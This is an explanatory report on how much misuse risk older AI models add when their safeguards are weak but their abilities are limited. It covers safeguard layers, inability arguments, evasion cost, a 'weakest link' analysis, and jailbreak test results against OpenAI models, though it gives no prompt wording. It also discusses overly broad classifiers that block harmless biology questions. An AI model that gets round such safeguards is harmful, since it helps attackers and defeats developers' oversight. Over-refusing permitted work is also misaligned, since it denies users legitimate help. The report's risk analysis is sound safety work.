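# How much misuse risk an older AI model adds when its safeguards are weak but its abilities are limited

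## Why older models are often both easier and less useful to misuse

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, release new versions every few months and usually keep the old ones available. Most people who stay with an old version have ordinary reasons, such as having built software around it or liking the way it writes. A small number of people use models to do harm, such as breaking into computers, running frauds or getting help with a weapon. For them, an old version is often easier to misuse than the newest one because its safeguards are weaker, but also less useful because it is less capable. AI safety researchers disagree about how far the limited abilities offset the weak safeguards, and therefore about the *net misuse risk* of keeping the old model, which is the expected harm with it available minus the expected harm if its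 developer withdrew it and everything else stayed the same.

### What happens to a model when its successor arrives

A *legacy model* here is a model still available to users after its developer has released a successor. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, as it stood in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* define the term more narrowly, as a model that no longer receives updates. The broader definition suits a discussion of risk better because a malicious user can misuse a model as long as it is available, whatever its developer calls it.

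By November 2026, OpenAI was sorting its models into three life-cycle states. An *active* model has no announced retirement. A *deprecated* model has a shutdown date but works until then. A model in *shutdown* no longer accepts requests through the standard API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach it. A legacy model can be active or deprecated, since an active model is not necessarily recent.

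OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialized variants and image models. It may retire preview models with two weeks' notice. OpenAI can withdraw a dangerous model sooner, because all of these periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Otherwise, customers' need for time to adapt determines the schedule. Short notice alone does not show that OpenAI used the exception. In October 2026, it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice without stating a reason.

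Anthropic, the maker of Claude, promises at least 60 days. A few dates from the two companies' lists show how long models last in practice:

| Model (date in its name) | Retirement announced | End of access through the developer's API | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| o3 (April 2025) | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
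| GPT-5 (August 2025) | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

Even these dates do not always end access. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they host. Each of these routes is an *endpoint*, an address or product surface through which users send requests to a particular model. One model can have several endpoints, and they close at different times. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February but left it in the API, where it will run for another eleven months. By then only about 0.1% of users chose it in the app each day, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. That figure is weak evidence about misuse, since malicious users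 are a tiny share of any model's users. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to download, have no shutdown date.

### The layers of protection, and why they do not travel backwards

*Safeguards* are the measures a developer uses to keep people from getting harmful help from a model. OpenAI's account of its preparations for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, describes three layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and a slower process that detects abusive users and disrupts their activity. Other developers use similar safeguards.

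*Refusal training* teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine every answer. To change the refusals, a developer has to train the model again. This technically produces a different model, which customers who chose a specific dated version for its steady behavior may not want.

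A *classifier* is a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might use two of them. One checks each request before it reaches the assistant, the other checks the request and the answer together, and both log what they block. Because the classifiers are separate from the assistant, the developer can retrain them without changing it, and in this design does so every 24 hours.

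Account monitoring targets users rather than single requests. In the same design, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. Staff review the worst cases and report them to the authorities, and identity checks make it hard for banned users to return under another name.

Developers often test the first layer, the model's own behavior, by itself. OpenAI noted that its published safety results for GPT-5.4 Thinking covered only this layer, and that it expected the other layers to reduce bad answers in real use. A poor score on a refusal test therefore does not show how exposed a legacy model is to misuse, because the other layers may or may not be in place.

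Mcmurchie (2026) wrote in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, that "safety isn't backdated on earlier models." This is true of refusal training, but developers can choose to add classifiers to older models. A classifier that reads text can in principle stand in front of any model, but the developer has to decide to put it there, pay to run it on every request and accept that it will block some innocent requests. Developers make that decision model by model. OpenAI, for example, fitted the safeguards on each of the three GPT-5.6 models to what that model could do. Some newer protections would also be awkward to move to older models. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read a model's internal signals instead of its text, and a developer has to train such a classifier on the particular model it will monitor.

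Even a model that has classifiers may not have them on every access route. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to models this way. The gap was unrelated to model age, but it shows that a safeguard covers only the endpoints where it is switched on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a regular check for such differences, in which the company sends identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to see whether the same content gets blocked.

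Bans are the easiest safeguard to extend to older models, since a developer that closes an account can close it for all its models at once. But in the design by Clymer and colleagues, the evidence for bans comes from the classifiers' logs, so a legacy model that runs without classifiers would also give the monitoring team less evidence.

### Uplift, thresholds, jailbreaks and evasion cost

*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other resources available to them, including search engines, textbooks and other models. A cookery site gives a lot of uplift to someone who has never cooked and almost none to a chef. Anthropic (2026), in a September report on abuse of its models, describes uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it. Clymer and colleagues compute it for society as a whole, as the expected harm with the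 safeguarded assistant on the market minus the expected harm with no assistant. Under each definition, uplift depends on the person and the alternatives as well as on the model.

A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. A year later, GPT-6 Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions as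 a result. Thresholds explain much of the difference in safeguards between old and new models, because the stronger safeguards arrive with the model that reaches the threshold, and the rule doesn't require developers to add them to earlier models that stayed below it.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its developer wants it to refuse. A *universal jailbreak* works across a whole domain of requests, and Clymer and colleagues also require its answers to be as good as those of the unrestricted model. Anthropic found, in what it calls limited testing, that most of the jailbreaks reported to it made the model's answers worse, sometimes substantially. The company also wrote that effective universal jailbreaks are publicly known for most current models that have no classifiers of the kind it runs. If so, a legacy model that relies on refusal training alone has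 little protection against a determined user.

*Evasion cost* is the time and effort a person must spend to get past a model's safeguards. Safeguards that can be beaten may still deter most people if beating them takes long enough. Clymer and colleagues propose to measure evasion cost by paying skilled testers to try. They would plot the hours each tester spends against the number of harmful requests they get answered, with each answer graded from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). Whenever the developer would have banned the tester's account, the time needed to get around the ban is added to the tester's hours. This curve is more informative than a single success because some harms take sustained help. For a biological weapon, Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

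### The argument in short

The case for not worrying much about legacy models runs as follows:

1. A model adds to the harm a person can do only so far as it gives help that the person would otherwise lack.
2. A legacy model can give less of that help than its successor.
3. Safeguards reduce harm by withholding help.
4. Therefore weak refusals on a legacy model matter less than equally weak refusals on its successor.

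Anthropic applies this reasoning to the models it keeps under its lighter set of protections. It believes these models add little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to an attacker, which is a stronger claim than the fourth line. The premises support only the conclusion that weak refusals matter *less* on the old model. To conclude that they matter *little*, a developer also has to show that the old model's abilities fall below the level at which serious harm begins, which requires testing the particular model for the particular harm.

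One objection is that users can choose among models. On this view, the model that matters most is the *weakest link*, the one that gives a malicious user the most useful help after accounting for the difficulty of evading its safeguards.

Much of the dispute depends on distinguishing three properties that people tend to conflate: being older, being less capable and being weakly safeguarded. In February 2026, Anthropic applied heavier protections to two legacy models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, than to a current one, Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in both cybersecurity and biology, including the smaller and cheaper Terra and Luna, so a less capable member of a family can still need strong safeguards. An open-weight model can be new and very capable, and anyone who downloads it runs it without its developer's classifiers and account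 monitoring.

An older model can still do harm, because it keeps its abilities when its successor comes out. If its safeguards fail, GPT-5 can still give a novice, in the last week before its shutdown, any help it could give in August 2025, when OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report on abuse, which run from December 2025 to August 2026, involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a covert campaign to copy a model's abilities, involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos class, according to the Florida broadcaster WDBO. Anthropic said that older models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been well below the threshold for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user, but also that it could not claim its models do no harm. Both can be true, because a model that is no use to a trained virologist may still be quite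 useful to a beginner or to someone attempting fraud.

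## The case that limited capability makes weak safeguards tolerable

The most explicit defense of light safeguards is in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in a chapter on people who might use AI to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic divided its models into two groups. Its argument that the stronger models are safe depends on their safeguards, while its argument for the weaker ones depends on what they cannot do. If the second argument is correct, it would hold even for a model with no working safeguards.

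### How Anthropic sorts its models

The two groups correspond to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which are bundles of protective measures. ASL-2 is a baseline of safe use and security. ASL-3 aims to withstand people who keep trying to misuse a model, and to stop most attackers from stealing its weights. In February 2026 the assignment looked like this:

| | Current models | Legacy models |
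|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 (heavier) | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| ASL-2 (lighter) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5 and other older, weaker models |

A model's row depends on its capability, not its age. The dividing line is Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. When Anthropic tested it, it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3, though it could still do so for Sonnet 4, the smaller model of the same generation. Anthropic has since required ASL-3 for every model whose general capabilities match or exceed those of Opus 4.

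Anthropic makes that comparison with automated tests. It saves expensive trials with human participants for models below the frontier, where the right level of safeguards is less obvious. Anthropic requires supporting evidence before it gives a weaker model light safeguards, but it gives a strong model heavy ones even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Opus 4 fell slightly short of the company's uplift threshold in a weapons-planning trial, and Anthropic gave it the heavier safeguards anyway.

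Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests and enforces a usage policy that bans them. Users can report dangerous answers, and a bug bounty rewards people who report universal jailbreaks. When customers *fine-tune* a model (train it further on their own data), Anthropic filters the data and checks automatically that the extra training has not weakened the model's refusals.

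ASL-3 is a much larger operation:

- Real-time classifiers block material that would help someone make a weapon.
- Staff vet the users who need an exemption from those classifiers. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions.
- A separate bounty program pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and has averaged more than 100 active hackers a month since May 2025.
- Outside firms search the dark web for jailbreaks on sale and for leaked access keys, especially keys that belong to exempt organizations.
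- Anthropic fixes the jailbreaks it learns of, and guards the model's weights more closely.

Anthropic described the lighter set only briefly, and explained that it had done so because it considers the catastrophic risk from these models low.

### Why a jailbreak cannot break the argument

Safety researchers call this kind of reasoning an *inability argument*. It has four steps:

1. Specify the harm and the person. In this chapter, the person is an individual or a member of a small group with limited resources, and the harm is an attack with catastrophic damage.
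2. Decide how much help from a model would make that person significantly more likely to succeed.
3. Take the model's safeguards away and measure how much help it gives.
4. If the unrestricted model gives too little help, conclude that nobody can get enough from the restricted one.

The last step works because a jailbreak only removes restrictions and cannot give a model knowledge of virology that it lacks. An attacker who defeats every safeguard gets, at most, the unrestricted model, which the developer already tested in the third step. For Anthropic's tests, participants in the planning trial used Claude with its safeguards removed, and specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days questioning both the normal model and a version that does not refuse. The specialists judged that Sonnet 4 had improved somewhat on its predecessor, but not enough to increase harm.

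Anthropic could not argue this way for Opus 4.6. For the ASL-3 models, it instead considers how an attacker might get months of help, such as by using a public jailbreak, buying a private one, stealing an exempt customer's key or stealing the weights. It then gives reasons why each is unlikely. Many of these reasons depend on present conditions, which can change. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic expected that highly effective public jailbreaks would exist on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it had not learned of any in more than six months, which was better than it had predicted. But it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones its own testers found.

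For as long as the model is on sale, the hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues has to keep measuring how hard its safeguards are to evade, because someone may find an easier method. An argument that the model lacks the ability to help with misuse doesn't require repeated measurement, as long as the model's abilities don't change after the developer measures them.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low", set in February, to "low", according to The Next Web. It did so because of an eleven-month gap in classifier coverage on its contractor platforms. Nobody had noticed the gap because the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers flagged. Many of the vendors that supplied the contractors had no screening that would have stopped a would-be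 attacker from being hired. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the old conversations, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that had not come from its own teams or from deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company still concluded that other gaps it did not know about had become more likely.

This kind of mistake weakens an argument only if the argument relies on safeguards. If the contractors had been talking only to Sonnet 4, the failure would not have affected Anthropic's case, because the ASL-2 measures do not include blocking classifiers.

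The argument also appeals to a developer with many old models because it does not depend on what competitors offer. Anthropic rated the risk in this category as very low even if every developer had models and practices like its own. That is a stronger claim than the one a developer can always make, that its model adds little risk because equally capable ones are available elsewhere.

The argument also extends from stronger models to weaker ones. In a separate chapter on *novel* weapons, designed to be worse than anything seen so far, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to help even a well-resourced team. It dealt with the rest of its models in one sentence, since they were all weaker. By June the argument no longer applied to the newest models. When Anthropic launched the next class, it wrote that it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons requests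 was enough, partly because well-resourced attackers might now benefit. The launch did not make Opus 4.6 any more capable, so a developer can lose the inability argument for its newest model and still keep it for older ones.

### What the argument takes for granted

The second and third steps are the difficult ones, because a developer has to decide how much help is too much and then measure help with a weapon without letting anyone build one. Anthropic acknowledged that it does not know how skilled real attackers would be and that its tests use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. It also noted that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that written instructions do not convey, matters. It raised these doubts about Opus 4 and stronger models, but they apply equally to the results that put Sonnet 4 on the lighter level.

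Trial scores could overstate a model's danger if tacit knowledge matters a great deal. They could also understate it if some attackers are more skilled than the people in the trials, because a model with mediocre scores might still supply the one thing those attackers lack. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi made a related objection to Anthropic's assumption that attackers need sustained help, arguing that someone may be stuck on only one step or a few, and that one conversation could be enough to get past it. This objection also applies to the inability argument, because a trial that grades a complete plan can give a low score to a model that is good at the step where a particular person is stuck.

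The inability argument is much safer to rely on if "fully accessible" means that people can only send requests to a model than if it means they can also retrain it. Anthropic removed some dangerous material from Opus 4.6's training data, but it thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly restore the missing abilities by fine-tuning.

The ASL sorting in February was also narrow in scope, because it was about chemical and biological catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, computer hacking has no chapter of its own or formal risk rating in Anthropic's risk reports, and no threshold in the policy behind them, although it prompted more of the changes in the August report than any other subject. An ASL-2 label is therefore not evidence about hacking or fraud.

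### The same trigger in company policies

The sorting follows a general rule, which Anthropic describes as making safeguards proportional to the risks it has identified and adding more when a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and traces parts of AI regulation in California, New York and the European Union to them. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels are capability thresholds of this kind. Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on its approach to AGI safety also describes first identifying dangerous capabilities and then restricting access to the models that have them.

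The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July pairs each threshold with the case a developer should then be able to make. Once a system can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make a catastrophic weapon, its developer should argue convincingly that individual users will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy describes how such a case changes over time when it discusses another danger, AI systems that might sabotage the organizations using them. At first the case can be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the systems cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer has to add monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how the systems tend to behave.

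This version of the policy requires arguments of this kind, where earlier versions assigned safety levels. Anthropic said it made the change because it cannot specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. The policy still uses "ASL-3 protections" for the classifiers, vetting and security that Anthropic promises to maintain or improve, and ai.rud.is found the term still in use in the August risk report. For legacy models, a footnote may be more important. It allows a developer to cover a broad category of models with a single analysis, so a developer that has argued convincingly that its weaker models are harmless does not have to repeat the argument with every release.

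A developer can also change its threshold. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons was the ability to "significantly help" attackers such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. Anthropic (2026) changed it to the ability to substitute for scarce human experts, in order to track the threat more closely. The Next Web reported that three months later, the company acknowledged that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. Under the old threshold, that acknowledgment would have made it hard to deny that the models met it.

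thezvi accepted that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that one. The blogger expects developers to redraw a threshold whenever a model that seems harmless crosses it, and also to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold that it technically had not. If so, the sorting depends on the developer's judgment at least as much as on its tests. This is less of a problem for a model far below the line, such as Opus 3, than for one just under it.

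### Handing risky requests to a weaker model

Anthropic put the view into practice on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, the first model from its most capable class, "Mythos", that the general public could use. Classifiers check every request to Fable 5. At launch, if a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to copy the model by training another one on its answers, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

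Anthropic has since expanded this arrangement. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 as the substitute for biology and chemistry, and still lists Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking techniques. According to a companion page, Opus 5 and its successor Opus 5.5 may also pass risky hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is now a legacy model, and it receives the hacking requests that several newer models will not answer.

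Press coverage sometimes presented limited capability as inability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 does not have the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that Opus 5 "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user" as Fable 5 can. This claim only compares the two models, and it would be true even if Opus 5 could give a malicious user a good deal of help.

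Anthropic did not treat Opus 4.8 as harmless. Under the rule it described in February, any model at least as capable as Opus 4 needs ASL-3 protection, which includes the bioweapons classifiers. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic confirmed that it had long used classifiers to block a narrow set of bioweapons requests. According to Anthropic's help page, Opus models also have real-time cybersecurity safeguards, which may block a request a second time after the switch to Opus. Anthropic directs security professionals to a verification program if these safeguards interfere with their work. These protections are weaker than Fable 5's. One of Anthropic's outside partners tested several models, including Opus 4.8, on harmful hacking requests and found Fable 5 the most robust.

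The strongest model's classifiers block a wide range of requests, and the next model's block a narrower range. If both sets work, they both block a request for help with a bioweapon. An ordinary virology question is blocked only by the first set, and the next model, which is good enough for most purposes, then answers it. This handover gives nobody new access, since users can already choose an Opus model directly. On the API, the switch happens only if the customer sets it up.

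For Fable 5 itself, Anthropic relies on making its safeguards hard to evade. Its classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tests when nobody tried to bypass the classifiers, and an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress toward one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks altogether, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to develop that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. If safeguards can do no better than that, a developer has good reason to argue, wherever it can, that its model lacks the ability to cause serious harm.

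### What lighter protection saves

The most visible benefit of weaker safeguards is fewer wrongful refusals. A classifier that has to catch nearly every dangerous request will also block many harmless ones, because its developer sets the boundary with a margin for error. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, the classifier blocked almost all biology questions, including those about lab results and symptoms. The company told Fortune (2026) that it knew it would block some benign requests at first and preferred this to a later release.

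Some overlap between medical research and weapons work is unavoidable. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on the toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic gave both examples to explain why it cannot easily tell medical requests from weapons requests. For the same reason, it had already hesitated in February to extend its strongest classifiers to everything that might contribute to a novel weapon. It was not sure the reduction in risk would justify the harm to useful research. If a model cannot give dangerous help, its developer can allow all of these ambiguous requests.

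Lighter protection is also cheaper. Anthropic has repeatedly altered its classifiers, in part to reduce their cost. A developer that applied the full ASL-3 measures to every old model would be paying to protect products whose users are steadily leaving. It might well retire those models sooner instead, and customers who had built software around a particular version would have to rebuild it. If light protection is safe for a model, the developer has less reason to retire it early.

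Weaker safeguards do spare users inconvenience, but the Fable 5 figures probably overstate how much. They come from a classifier that Anthropic deliberately made too broad so that it could release the model weeks or months earlier. In August 2026, after rewriting the biology classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related handovers to the weaker model in its tests. Professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design was still handed over, but two months of work had removed much of the inconvenience for people asking everyday questions. A developer that put a similarly refined classifier in front of an older model might therefore annoy far fewer people than Fable 5 did in June.

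## The case that the least guarded model sets the level of risk

The inability argument covers one model at a time, but a person who wants to do harm can pick whichever model is most useful. If a developer makes its newest model very hard to misuse but keeps selling an older one with weak safeguards, that person can use the older one. The new safeguards then protect the public only to the extent that the older model gives worse help.

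### Why the average is the wrong measure

Suppose someone can choose among three models. The invented figures below show how many hours of work each model would save them and how many hours they would need to get past its safeguards.

| Model | Hours saved | Hours spent on evasion | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Older | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Small and free | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The person picks the older model and saves a net 55 hours. In general, if model *i* saves *hᵢ* hours and its safeguards take *cᵢ* hours to evade, the person's net saving is max(*hᵢ* − *cᵢ*) across the available models.

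Suppose the newest model's safeguards had taken only 5 hours to beat. The person would have used that model and gained 95 hours. The stronger safeguards cut the newest model's value from 95 hours to 10, but the person's actual gain fell only to 55 because the older model was still available. Strengthening those safeguards further would not reduce this person's gain. If the developer withdrew the older model, the gain would fall to 30 hours, which the person could still get from the small free model.

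The average net gain in the table is about 32 hours, but a serious attacker doesn't pick a model at random. The average also falls whenever a company releases another well-guarded model, so the company could report steadily better average safety for years while the attacker's best option stayed just as good.

This argument assumes that people compare models and know roughly how well guarded each one is, but many probably don't. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, some of the people who had asked ChatGPT such questions since the summer of 2025 received step-by-step guides. Someone who asks the chatbot they already have open gets whatever model the company has put behind it, so that default matters more for them than which other models are available. A patient attacker, however, may do better than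 the formula suggests by using several models together.

### One jailbreak on five OpenAI models

In October 2025, NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reported results from testing a single jailbreak on five OpenAI models then on offer. Its journalists asked about topics including homemade explosives, napalm, chemical agents, and biological and nuclear weapons.

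| Model | Where people could use it | How often the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's main model | 0 of 20 tests |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT, after a user reached a usage limit | 49% |
| o4-mini | ChatGPT, as an older option | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Free download | 243 of 250 tests (97.2%) |

NBC News withheld the prompt's wording because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several of the models. It is unclear how widely known the prompt was. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238* (2025), an entry in a public catalog of AI failures, calls it publicly documented. NBC's article mentions thousands of public jailbreaks but describes this one as a method the journalists found. If the prompt was already public, anyone who came across it could have evaded the safeguards with almost no effort.

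ChatGPT automatically switched users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini once they reached a usage limit, which was ten messages in five hours for free users and 160 messages in three hours for Plus subscribers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, confirms that mini versions handled the remaining queries. Anthropic's later arrangement for Fable 5 hands a request to a weaker model when the request looks risky. ChatGPT's switch depended on how much someone had used the service, so a free user could end up with the weaker safeguards without knowing that ChatGPT had more than one model.

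Of the four models the prompt worked on, only o4-mini was a legacy model. GPT-5-mini was released with GPT-5, and the two gpt-oss models came out the same week. OpenAI lists the small reasoning model in the GPT-5 family as o4-mini's successor, so the fall in success rate from 93% on o4-mini to 49% on GPT-5-mini suggests that protection against this prompt improved between generations. The improvement may have made little practical difference, because if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a person would need an average of about two tries on GPT-5-mini and slightly more than one on o4-mini, a difference of perhaps a minute. The gap would matter more if GPT-5-mini reliably refused certain questions and answered others, but the published rates do not show whether it did.

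GPT-5 refused all twenty times, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a jailbreak that works up to about 14% of the time. The result also covers only one prompt. OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025) reports that within days of the model's release, the security firm NeuralTrust used a different method to get it to produce instructions for a Molotov cocktail. GPT-5 was probably harder to misuse than o4-mini, but someone with a different jailbreak might have found a much smaller gap.

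The journalists also tried their prompt on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, all of which declined to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They tested several of OpenAI's models but only the newest ones from its competitors, whereas an attacker could also have chosen from the competitors' older models.

### How o4-mini scored 0.99 in April

Six months earlier, o4-mini had looked very well protected. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported two jailbreak tests. One used prompts collected from red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The other was StrongReject, an academic benchmark of common jailbreaks. The score in each is the share of answers that do not violate OpenAI's policy, and o4-mini scored 0.99 on the first and 0.96 on the second. On the same scale, a jailbreak that works 93% of the time gives a score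 of 0.07.

Both results can be correct, because a benchmark averages over many jailbreaks and an attacker needs only one. Suppose a test uses 100 jailbreaks equally often, and 99 never work but one always does. The model scores 0.99, yet anyone who knows the working jailbreak can get an answer every time. Averaging over models similarly hides the best model for an attacker.

The two sets of prompts were also chosen differently. OpenAI tested o4-mini against known jailbreaks, which are the easiest for a developer to prepare for, while NBC's journalists reported on a prompt because it worked. Their 93% is therefore a poor estimate of how o4-mini would respond to a typical jailbreak, but a much better guide to what a person could get from the model after finding an effective one. Some of the difference may also come from the questions and the grading, since OpenAI used an automated grader and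 NBC's article does not set out a scoring rule.

Scores this close to the maximum do not help much in comparing old models with new ones either. On a later version of StrongReject, OpenAI gave o3, the larger model released with o4-mini, between 0.985 and 0.995 depending on the type of request. GPT-5's reasoning version scored between 0.995 and 0.999. GPT-5's faster version, which answered most ordinary questions, scored about the same as GPT-4o, the model it replaced. Nobody could have predicted from scores like these that one prompt would almost always work on o4-mini but fail in all 20 attempts on GPT-5.

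OpenAI had said that the gpt-oss models performed about as well as o4-mini on jailbreak benchmarks, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). That comparison roughly held in the journalists' test, where the models did about equally badly.

April's system card did contain one warning about o4-mini. In a milder test, OpenAI told each model to act as a math tutor without giving away the answer, then had a simulated student try to trick it. When the instruction came from the system message, which is supposed to have the highest priority, o4-mini scored 0.69, compared with 0.91 for o3 and 1.0 for the older o1. A leaked math answer is harmless, but the result suggests that o4-mini was easier to talk out of its instructions than the larger models. OpenAI noted that smaller models are usually worse at following instructions. This is a concern for companies that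 switch users who run out of messages to a small, cheap model.

### What the journalists did not measure

The test mainly measured how hard the safeguards are to evade (*c* in the formula) and provided very little evidence about the value of the help (*h*). The journalists counted how often a model agreed to answer. They did not check most of the answers for accuracy or compare people using the models with people using a search engine, so the percentages do not measure uplift.

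NBC News asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to review ten answers about biological weapons. Many of the steps appeared correct, and some were technically advanced. But they seemed to come from different sources and would probably not have worked as a complete set of instructions. All ten answers came from gpt-oss-120b, so we can't judge the quality of o4-mini's or GPT-5-mini's answers from this review.

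OpenAI's reply pointed to its other safeguards. A spokesperson told NBC News that asking for help with mass harm violates the company's usage policies, that it might ban someone who keeps asking such questions, and that it constantly refines its models. The journalists had sent in their findings after OpenAI invited reports of vulnerabilities in August. Bans could make evasion considerably harder for someone who needs months of help, even if the model answers every request. The article does not mention whether OpenAI suspended any accounts during the tests.

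Anthropic's argument about limited capability fits o4-mini fairly well. OpenAI judged the model to be below its High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High in biology. So the older option in ChatGPT had weaker refusals but, by OpenAI's assessment, less dangerous capabilities. That is a good reason not to read the 93% as a 93% chance of helping a bioterrorist. It is less reassuring for the questions on homemade explosives or bank fraud, where a model well below the High threshold may still be useful.

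### Will today's safeguards still hold later?

The options available to attackers also change over time. Mcmurchie's November 2026 post argued that a model's safeguards stay the same while attackers learn more, and that some of its abilities remain just as dangerous. Mcmurchie had found old language models easy to jailbreak and wondered whether Fable 5.2 would be equally easy in five years. The post predicts that by 2035 jailbreaking it will be trivial and its knowledge of biology will be as deadly as it was in 2026. If so, *c* in the formula shrinks every year but *h* does not.

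The choice of biology matters because a model's knowledge of software flaws loses value as people fix them, but nobody can patch the human immune system, and vaccines take time. Mcmurchie also lists attacks on air traffic control and mass carjackings of electric vehicles, and admits that these are guesses.

NBC's test gives the argument some support. OpenAI had known about the jailbreak before the article appeared, yet the prompt still seemed to work on several models. Mcmurchie's own evidence is weaker than it looks, because old models may be easy to jailbreak simply because their developers protected them badly. If so, we can learn little from their weakness about how a well-protected model will age. Fable 5 had classifiers from the start, and Anthropic can keep retraining them. *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* (2026), by the AI security group 0DIN, reports 130 working jailbreaks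 for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and at least 11 for Fable 5. These counts come from a single period, so they show that newer models started out better protected, but not how fast the protection wears away. Even Fable 5 is still vulnerable, since an attacker needs only one working jailbreak.

A developer can also withdraw a model entirely, and OpenAI and Anthropic usually do so long before a model is nine years old. The 2035 scenario therefore applies mainly to models that people can download. Mcmurchie accepts this and writes that the danger could come from an open-source equivalent released next year instead of from Fable 5.2 itself. This makes the argument more convincing as a warning about open weights, but less relevant to whether a company should keep an old model running on its own servers for another year.

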